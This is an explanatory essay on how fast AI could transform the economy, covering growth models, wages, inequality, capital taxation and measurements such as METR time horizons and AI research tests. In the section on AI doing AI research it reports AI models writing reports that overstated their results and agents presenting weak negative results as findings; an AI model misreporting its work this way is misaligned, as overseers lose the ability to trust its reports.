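A narrow acceleration is more likely if good training data runs out. Genewein and colleagues think AI may get around a shortage by learning from its own attempts at tasks, both in simulations and in the real world. Simulation is fast, but real-world practice is limited by how long physical events take.

New hardware also takes time, but the economy could create another feedback loop. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips to build still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening within AI companies. The loop could continue slowly even if software progress stalled, which is one reason Halstead thinks the transition from automated coder to expert-level AI is quite unlikely to take more than five years.

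### From software to factories

For software progress to transform most people's material lives within a few years, the number of robots would also have to grow quickly, because even an AI system that out-thinks every scientist can't do physical work such as building houses without machines. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) explains why economists' standard models allow such rapid change. In those models, growth usually becomes explosive when an economy can turn its output into more labour. Robots would make this possible because factories could produce them as additional workers.

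In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe how AI could speed up the growth of physical production. At first, AI would direct human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots would replace those workers and build more robots and factories. If AI did all the thinking but physical technology stayed at today's level, they estimate that the stock of robots and factories could double about once a year. Eventually, microscopic machines might copy themselves in days or weeks, as some living things do.

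The last of these estimates is the most speculative, because it relies on comparisons with biology and on extrapolating how costs fall as production grows. The one-year doubling time needs no new science of that kind, but it needs robots that can do all the work people do in mines, power stations and factories, and it depends on how much of the output goes back into making more machines.

For example, suppose robots and factories worth $3 million produce goods worth $1 million a year without human help, and 5% of the equipment wears out each year. The table compares different ways of using the output.

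| Share of output used to make more robots and factories | Yearly growth | Time to double | Time to grow a thousandfold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of it | 28% | 2.8 years | 28 years |
| Half | 12% | 6.3 years | 63 years |
| A third | 6% | 11.7 years | 116 years |

With Davidson and Hadshar's doubling time of one year, growing a thousandfold would take only ten years. Robots that worked around the clock, or that AI had redesigned to be cheaper, would bring the figures in the table closer to theirs. Shortages of land, copper or electricity would slow growth, as would the years it takes to get permission for a mine or a power line.

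An automated economy that began at a thousandth the size of today's industry could therefore take from a decade to more than a century to match it, even if AI had already surpassed people at all intellectual work. Much of the difference depends on how owners and governments divide its output between new machines and things people want now, such as homes and medical care. A country preparing for war might put nearly everything into new factories. Voters who had just lost their wages would probably want a larger share for themselves, which would slow the expansion but let them benefit from it sooner.

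## Economic models of growth limits and of who gets the income

The self-building factories in the last example needed no human help. Economists have mostly modelled an earlier stage, in which machines do much of the work but people still do some essential tasks. These models address both speed and social outcome, because the assumption that limits growth also largely determines workers' share of income.

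### Weak links

That assumption concerns how easily one kind of work can replace another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If machine work becomes 10% cheaper compared with human work, firms will use about 20% more machine work for each hour of human work when the elasticity is 2, but only about 5% more when it is 0.5, as in the inelastic case Nordhaus described. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, because people buy them in equal numbers even if one becomes cheaper.

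Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, assume that the elasticity of substitution between the economy's tasks is below 1, so no amount of one task can make up for a shortage of another. Growth comes to depend on tasks that are "essential and yet hard to improve", which economists call weak links.

The arithmetic is simplest when the elasticity is exactly 0.5, because output is then a weighted harmonic mean of the amounts of each task done. Average speed is also a harmonic mean, so a train that covered half its route instantly and the rest at its old speed would only double its average speed. Likewise, if half of all tasks, measured by current spending, became free and unlimited, output would only double. If 95% did, output would rise twentyfold.

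A twentyfold rise over 50 years is growth of about 6% a year, three times the usual American rate. Over a century it is 3% a year, and over ten years it is 35%. The elasticity determines how much there is to gain from automating a given share of tasks, but the growth rate also depends on how fast the automation happens.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula:

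output after ÷ output before = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here s is the share of spending on the tasks that become free, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity. The table applies this formula to several cases.

| Tasks that become free | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software (2% of the economy) | up 0.9% | up 2% | up 6% |
| All cognitive work (about a third) | up 19% | up 50% | 3.4 times as large |
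| Half of all tasks | up 35% | twice as large | 8 times as large |
| 95% of all tasks | 3.6 times as large | 20 times as large | 8,000 times as large |

Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3. There is good evidence that the elasticity between labour and capital has been below 1 in the past, including a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. But those studies covered machines that needed people to run them. The last row shows how much the result depends on whether the figure for AI is 0.3 or 0.75.

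The table also leaves out a large source of gains, because the formula holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed. Suppose people did all the work at the start and half of the tasks became free. If the people who had done those tasks moved to the other half and worked equally well there, they would double its output, and the economy would be four times its original size instead of twice. With 95% of tasks free, it would be 400 times as large, which over 50 years is growth of almost 13% a year. Few people could retrain that easily, but growth could exceed 6% a year even with an elasticity of 0.5.

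Physical resources, like people, could be a weak link. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) points out that AI will not create more land or natural resources, so energy and physical goods would stay somewhat scarce however cheap cognitive work became.

### Simulating the next fifty years

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the American private sector would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since then, even with machines improving as fast as they did. Automation raises productivity mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster.

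They then simulate the future in a model where automation produces more ideas and those ideas make more automation possible. In one version, machines throughout the economy keep improving at their historical pace. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are just 13% higher than if growth had never accelerated. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, well above the actual American rate, then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

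The slow version depends on an uncertain measurement of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) makes the argument without equations. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide what to calculate. Jones adds that weak links could delay the benefits of AI while making its dangers arrive sooner. Large gains require AI to automate nearly every link, whereas an attacker needs to break only one, such as the financial system.

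Jones doesn't think growth will stay slow forever. In the journal version, which 冷眸 (2026) published in Chinese as *AI与我们的经济未来*, he writes that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually automated almost all the weak links. (Anthropic approached Jones about a job after he had finished the paper, and he has worked there on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026.)

People who expect faster growth mostly reject the model's inputs. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040 because it expects automation to come earlier than Jones considers. It also objects to the low elasticity and the fixed list of tasks. The list matters because people can change what they buy and how they make it. If live teaching stayed expensive while AI tutors were free, many families would switch to the tutors, and live teaching would stop being a bottleneck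 for them. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing old tasks, but not for new kinds of goods that avoid a task altogether.

Epoch AI built a rival model, GATE, in which the economy can grow by more than 20% a year once AI has automated only 30% of tasks. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that growth above 30% a year requires automating roughly 50–70% of tasks. These results conflict less with weak-link models than they seem to, because even in a weak-link economy, automating 30% of tasks and moving the workers to the remaining tasks could double output if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5. Growth would average 19% a year if that doubling took four years and less than 2% if it took forty, so the growth rate depends heavily on how quickly the tasks are automated.

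### Acemoglu's low estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who later won a Nobel prize. In 2024, he calculated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.064% a year. He lowered this limit to 0.53% after allowing for affected tasks that are hard for AI to learn, according to the abstract that FT Alphaville quoted.

His method multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each. Price of Thinking's *Productivity growth* gives the main inputs: AI could help with about a fifth of American work tasks, and firms could profitably automate about a quarter of those soon, which is about 5% of all tasks. A total of 0.66% therefore implies an average saving of about 13% of each task's cost.

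The multiplication is sound for small changes, so the disagreement is about the inputs. Goldman Sachs used larger inputs and got a total about twenty times as high. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated an extra 0.7 percentage points of growth a year.

Acemoglu also left out the possibility that AI would speed up science, because he thought such large advances unlikely within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that faster science is probably the most important way AI could affect growth. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) notes that low estimates like his also consider only models of about GPT-4's ability. AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. Acemoglu's figure is best read as an estimate of what the AI of 2024 would do if it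 improved little, and it has almost no bearing on a transformation lasting 50 or 100 years.

### The case against double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are growing explosively, but think annual economic growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline and ask readers to consider income levels before growth rates. Doubling incomes in 15 years requires growth of only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

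Moll and Imas acknowledge that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth, but they argue that it would require five things at once. Automation would have to be fast and reach the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on what machines make, rather than shift their money to land or to services they want a human to provide. Firms would need enough buyers to justify investing, AI-driven cyberattacks would have to stay under control, and AI would have to automate research so that technological progress accelerated.

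The five conditions are connected, so the outcome is less improbable than a list of them makes it look. AI that automated research would probably also speed up automation elsewhere. The final condition may not be necessary, since the self-building factories described earlier grew by 28% a year with no improvement in technology. The conditions about speed and spending are much harder to avoid, at least within 15 years.

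Moll and Andrew Ho have bet $240,000 on this against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others, according to Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill's side wins if American output per person rises by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. They break even if the chance of that is 20%. Accepting the bet may mean they believe the chance is higher, because the prize would be worth less to them in a country that had just become so much richer.

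In October 2026, the Australian economist John Quiggin republished his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026). He thought the review already contained the relevant analysis. In it, he argued that people whose lives centre on computers see rapid change and overlook how little has changed in things like transport. He could download shelves of books in minutes, but his copy of Kurzweil's had taken six weeks to arrive from the United States, as long as a book would have taken to reach his great-grandfather by steamship.

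In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) examines the elasticity of demand for computing, which measures how much more computing people buy when its price falls. Like Nordhaus, he asks whether they will buy enough for computing's share of the economy to grow. For decades the elasticity has been close to 1, so the share has barely changed. Quiggin currently finds it slightly more plausible that AI will transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, and leave most others largely unaffected, but he says nobody can tell for sure.

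His evidence concerns computing that people used as a tool, and demand for machines that replace workers could be much higher. Economists can't yet settle this with data. *What Remains Scarce After AGI* (2026), a conversation with Imas and the economist Philip Trammell, emphasizes that nobody knows the relevant demand elasticities and that the standard database of job tasks is out of date.

### When wages rise, stall or fall

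The same models can also be used to calculate wages. In a small version of Aghion and colleagues' model with an elasticity of 0.5, people supply one unit of work and machines supply three. Machines do some tasks as well as people and cannot do the others. Under competition, each worker earns what one more worker would add to output.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
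| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 96% |
| 50% | 3.0 | 2.3 | 75% |
| 60% | 3.6 | 2.0 | 57% |
| 75% or more | 4.0 | 1.0 | 25% |

Wages rise at first because machines make some tasks plentiful, which makes the tasks that still need people more valuable. As automation spreads from none of the tasks to half of them, the wage more than doubles even though the labour share falls from 100% to 75%, because the economy grows faster than labour's share of it shrinks.

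Wages fall once about half the tasks are automated. Workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, while the three units of machinery are spread more thinly over more tasks. At 75% automation, people and machines are equally scarce, and a worker earns only what a machine would earn for the same work.

More machines can reverse the fall in wages. If their number doubles while automation goes from 50% to 75%, the wage rises from 2.3 to 2.6. So wages depend on how fast engineers automate new tasks compared with how fast firms build machines to do them. If automation suddenly sped up and firms couldn't build machines fast enough, wages could drop even though output was rising.

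Once machines can do everything, building more of them still raises output but no longer raises what each worker adds to it. In the example, the wage would stay at 1.0 with a hundred units of machinery, while the labour share fell to 1%. The wage could fall below 1.0 if people and machines both needed something scarce, such as land or energy, because running more machines would raise its price.

More elaborate models reach similar results. According to Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) distinguish paths to AGI on which wages rise, stagnate or collapse. In Pascual Restrepo's 2025 model, wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. In a review revised in 2026, Trammell and Korinek explain when extensive automation changes labour's share and the long-run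 pattern of growth.

Near-complete automation can divide income very differently from complete automation. Aghion and colleagues consider an economy that automates a fixed fraction of its remaining tasks every year. People do fewer and fewer tasks but still get about two-thirds of all income, because machine-made goods become so cheap that people spend most of their money on other things. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the owners of capital eventually receive all income if machines take over every task, but their share eventually falls to zero if a few per cent of tasks always need people. In the slow version of the simulation, growth looks almost the same in either case for the next 75 years, so voters could hardly tell from growth figures which outcome they were heading for.

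These wages are averages that assume workers are interchangeable. A translator who loses her job cannot quickly become an electrician, so she gains little if electricians' pay triples. A transformation over 70 years could mostly affect people choosing their first career, whereas one over ten years would force millions to retrain mid-career.

### Would inequality grow without limit?

If wages stop mattering, income depends on who owns the machines. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because rich people save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. Hammers lose value when there aren't enough workers to use them, so when the rich accumulated more capital, returns fell and wages rose. But if machines can replace workers, owners can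 keep adding machines without driving down returns much, and this check on inequality disappears.

Ownership is already very unequal. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. People in the poorer half who own anything mostly own part of a house, which would be of little use in an automated economy.

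Trammell and Patel estimate that if everyone saved the same share of their income and earned the same returns, the Gini coefficient for income might level off at about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. The coefficient would keep rising above 0.95 if the richest people saved more and earned higher returns. Poor countries would also stop catching up, because they have done so mainly by putting underused labour to work with imported machines.

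This widening could be slow, and most owners could still get much richer. Suppose a richer family's wealth grows by 10% a year and a poorer family's by 8%. After 50 years, the ratio of the richer family's wealth to the poorer family's has grown two and a half times, but the poorer family has 47 times what it started with. A family that started with nothing and has lost its wages still has nothing. For the first two generations, having no capital would matter far more than earning a lower return on it.

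*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), a reply to the essay, addresses the claims that the labour share will go to zero and that a capital tax is essentially the only remedy. Albrecht found the essay's argument hard to follow because it combines so many separate questions, including how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax.

If robots earn $1 million a year but $600,000 worth of them wear out, their owners have only $400,000 to spend or add to their wealth. Labour's share of the income that people can use is therefore larger than its share of total output.

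Workers can also bear part of a capital tax. In the wage example with half of tasks automated, doubling the machinery raises wages from 2.3 to 2.9, so workers would lose that increase if a tax prevented the new investment. Under full automation, the wage is 1.0 with or without the extra machinery. A heavy capital tax therefore costs workers more during the transition than after it.

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz questions the essay's premises and complains that economists who debate AI often leave their key assumptions unstated. One important assumption here is that today's property rights survive. A share in a company will only be worth something a century from now if courts and governments, or whatever replaces them, still enforce ownership of it.

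### Taxes, public ownership and basic income

Even without runaway inequality, technological progress would leave some people worse off unless others compensated them. Korinek and Stiglitz explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* that it would benefit everyone automatically only if people could have insured themselves against its effects in advance. Nobody can buy insurance against being born into a family without capital, so sharing the gains generally requires redistribution.

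Trammell and Patel favour a high, progressive and preferably global tax on capital. They admit that it would slow growth, and more than it would today, because saving creates the new machines in an automated economy. Hemel (2024), in *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, explains that in standard theory the ideal capital tax is zero before anyone has saved and 100% once all saving is over, because a tax can't change decisions people have already made. Real governments are always between those two points, and owners who expect a 100% tax later will stop investing.

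Owners can also move their money to countries with lower taxes. If capital earns 5% a year, an investor who sends all new investment to such a country needs about a decade to have twice as much there as at home. At a return of 100% a year, it takes one year or less. Robot factories would not need skilled local workers, so they could be built almost anywhere. Land can't move, but Trammell and Patel note that natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, which limits what a tax on them could raise.

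One alternative they consider is a flat tax on consumption, paid back to everyone in equal amounts. In their model, it would not discourage saving, but it would still let a few people end up owning everything. Another is a tax on large inheritances, which would probably discourage saving less than taxing the living, because people tend to care less about what they leave behind than about what they can spend.

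Under public ownership, the state receives dividends instead of taxing them. Suppose an automated economy produces $100,000 per person a year and 95% of it goes to capital. A 30% tax on that capital income would pay everyone $28,500 a year, before accounting for any investment the tax drives abroad or prevents. A public fund that owned 30% of all capital would earn the same amount, though it would have to reinvest some of it to keep its share as the economy grew. The fund could also own shares in foreign companies, so it would lose less when factories moved abroad. Its shares would also give it votes in those companies.

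Trammell and Patel point out that the state could go further by owning all capital and sharing the proceeds equally, which might even be efficient if large investors earn higher returns. But they think private ownership is worth preserving, mainly because it spreads power. O'Neill and colleagues would rather treat AI itself as a commons and add a wealth tax and a basic income.

A basic income needs a tax or a public fund to pay for it. It can prevent poverty without changing who owns anything. In the example above, a grant of $28,500 would rise to $285,000 if the economy grew tenfold and the tax rate stayed the same. That would support a comfortable life even if the owners were thousands of times richer, as long as they or their governments kept agreeing to pay it.

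A public investment fund is easier to build early. A government that bought a tenth of the stock market before a boom would still own a tenth of those companies afterwards. If it waited until wages had collapsed, it would have little tax revenue from workers to spend on shares. But a fund that held only publicly traded companies could miss much of the growth. Private firms now hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000, and Trammell and Patel expect AI start-ups, whose ownership is even more concentrated, to grow fastest.

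## Measurements of present AI systems and their use

The growth models differ mainly in how many tasks machines take over and how quickly. Researchers can now observe the start of that process by testing what AI can do and counting who uses it. Most of these measurements cover only a few years, and the tests suggest a much faster change than the usage figures do.

### The length of task that AI can finish

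The best-known measure of AI's progress is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long tasks take people. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in programming, machine learning and computer security. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how its chance of success falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the AI a 50% chance of success. The AI usually works several times faster than a person.

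GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

| When METR published the result | AI system | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2.3 hours |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours |
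| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |
| November 2026 (new tasks) | GPT-6 Astra | about a working week |

METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 and every 131 days since 2023. That month, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she considered this much too low. The last row of the table comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information and gives the latest doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

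The individual values are much less certain than the trend. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because few tasks in the old set were long enough to challenge it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. At the latest doubling time, a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress.

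Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that, for AI, a task that takes a person half an hour is barely harder than one that takes two minutes, but difficulty rises steadily beyond half an hour. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. AI passed through the easy stretch in about 2023 and 2024, so the scale probably accounts for some of the faster growth in those years. It can't account for the growth of 2026, when the horizons were all far above half an hour.

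### Tests and ordinary work

METR's original tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can score. The people timed on them start with no knowledge of the project, so an employee who knows the code may need much less than a week for a "week-long" task. METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do the work of an employee's eight-hour day.

METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that depend more on judgment. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI for METR to use. METR's employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below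 the bar" a year earlier. AI's judgment is therefore also improving, but from a lower starting point.

AI systems also do worse in real workplaces than on tests. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). That suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours on OpenAI's own work, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

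Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between AI's time horizon on METR's scale and its horizon for work inside OpenAI is far larger when AI has to succeed 80% of the time. He puts the METR horizon for September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his figure for OpenAI, so the OpenAI figure would be about 12 minutes. But he estimated the 26.7 hours from AI's scores on other tests, and the ratio falls to 33 when he compares the same models. He also discusses the objection that some of what employees ask for may be impossible. If a fifth of the requests were impossible, an AI would have to complete all the others to reach 80%, however short they were.

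The date of onset depends more on whether the gap is growing than on how large it is. If the horizon for real work doubles as fast as METR's, it will go from three hours to 40 in a little over a year. Naam thinks the real-work horizon is growing much more slowly, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far less between June and October than the trend implied. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to settle this, but longer records of the same kind would be more useful for forecasting onset than even harder tests.

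### Mathematics in 2026

AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer. About 10,000 agents working for 88 hours found OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, according to Live Science. That equals about a century of continuous work by one agent. The solution came nearly three decades before the median date in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, according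 to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Four days after Alpöge's release, OpenAI published solutions to two problems in optimisation. The researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them the field's two big open problems in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). One solution is an efficient method for linear programming, which businesses use for problems such as scheduling and routing. The number of steps the method takes does not depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have.

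When software can check the work, a company can run thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes. It can also train AI on correct answers without paying experts to mark them. Very few jobs allow automatic checking, and some results, such as those of the medical treatments mentioned earlier, take years to judge.

The proofs are strong evidence that intellectual difficulty alone will not hold AI back for 50 years. They are much weaker evidence about work whose results are slow or hard to judge. They provide almost no evidence about how long the transformation would take, because a proof can be finished and certified without changing how any household lives.

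### Can AI do AI research?

A computer can measure whether a training method improves a model, but people still have to decide which methods are worth trying. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI could come up with a new method itself. It asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to find a method as good as one that people had recently invented and that the models had never seen.

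Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models achieved more, but still less than the human method. These newer models already had information about the human method, so their results are poor evidence of an ability to invent.

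In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set a broader task. They obtained two papers that researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet made public. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's research question, six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

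The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested sensible ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

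Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. In a second test, on one of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways. Kirgis and colleagues had not yet tested Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since.

### What the laboratories report

OpenAI's own account, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), reports that its median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of the year, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices. Agents across the research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked less in total than humans.

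Those figures measure activity, and OpenAI warns that research as a whole will probably not speed up as much. Its researchers ran more experiments, but they also had more computing power. People still stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern" and aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

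METR estimates that Anthropic's AI is improving about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz adds that the acceleration is much easier to see when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. With only the public models, the record could also fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate.

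Outsiders cannot fully check this result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help its competitors. METR also acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

A smaller pilot experiment, described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the secrecy. People had eight hours to make a training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the pilot compared two AI models, it doesn't measure any speed-up the older one already provided over working without AI. The task was also pure engineering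 with a clear measure of success, the kind of work AI does best.

The failed papers are compatible with the faster progress at Anthropic. If engineering takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, research goes twice as fast even if AI contributes no good ideas. For research to go ten times as fast, AI would have to take over the work that fills 90% of a researcher's time, including much of the judgment that the agents lacked. A doubling is therefore good evidence that the feedback described earlier has begun, but weaker evidence that a tenfold acceleration is close. It is relevant to how long the transformation would take only through that feedback, because other industries would still have to make use of the results of faster AI research.

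### Use at work

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter, but only 16% used it daily. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

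These counts are a crude measure of how much has changed, because a firm where one person drafts emails with a chatbot counts as much as one where agents do a whole department's work. The share of firms using AI could therefore stay level while AI's effects grew quickly, or rise to 100% while AI had little effect.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate that AI has increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Some releases contain more improvements than others, so the 30% may understate the gain. But downloads did not rise to match the extra code either, which suggests that much of it was of little value to users.

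Poor-quality code is not the obvious explanation. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes they submitted doubled, and the share that the firm later undid did not rise. Programmers can evidently produce twice as much acceptable code even if their companies do not have twice as many good uses for it.

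### Young workers

The evidence on employment is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reports in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but total employment there has not discernibly fallen.

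Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, so something else must explain at least part of the Canadian decline. A weak economy usually affects new entrants first, because it is easier for employers not to hire than to dismiss. The American and French comparisons between more and less exposed jobs partly account for this, but the more exposed jobs, many of them in technology, may have had problems unrelated to AI.

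If AI is the cause, how long the change takes will depend partly on how employers respond. If firms only stopped hiring, an occupation would take about 40 years to empty, as its youngest workers reached retirement. If they also dismissed people, it could empty within a few years. The French pattern of less hiring but no clear fall in headcount is so far closer to the slower case.

### Robots

Physical work has changed less. In *World Robotics 2025*, the International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.66 million industrial robots in use at the end of 2024, 9% more than a year before. The world has roughly 3.5 billion workers, or about 750 for each robot. Most of the robots weld, lift or assemble in factories laid out for them. Robotaxis work in much less orderly surroundings, but Waymo's San Francisco fleet is tiny compared with the number of industrial robots.

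At 9% a year, robots would need about 77 years to become as numerous as today's workers. That falls in the middle of the 50-to-100-year range and is a reasonable projection if robots do not change. But one robot can do the work of several people or only part of one person's work, and the growth rate reflects what robots can do now. A robot that could clean a hotel room or wire a house would have far more buyers, and factories could expand to meet the demand.

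### Extending the trends

The same method gives an absurd result for the time horizon. If the time horizon started at a working week and kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach a working year in less than two years. In about 22 years, a single AI system could finish a task that would take everyone now alive about as long as the universe has existed. The trend must therefore slow down, or the measure must become meaningless, long before 50 years have passed.

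The data cannot show when growth in the time horizon will slow. Many technologies follow an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off. METR found no sign of a slowdown when it introduced the measure, but explains that tiny differences in the early data can imply very different ceilings. If the horizon were heading for a ceiling a thousand times above its present level, it would now be only about 0.1% below a pure exponential, a gap too small to detect when the measurements could be off by a factor of two. The record covers only seven years, so a 50-year forecast would extend it to about eight times its length.

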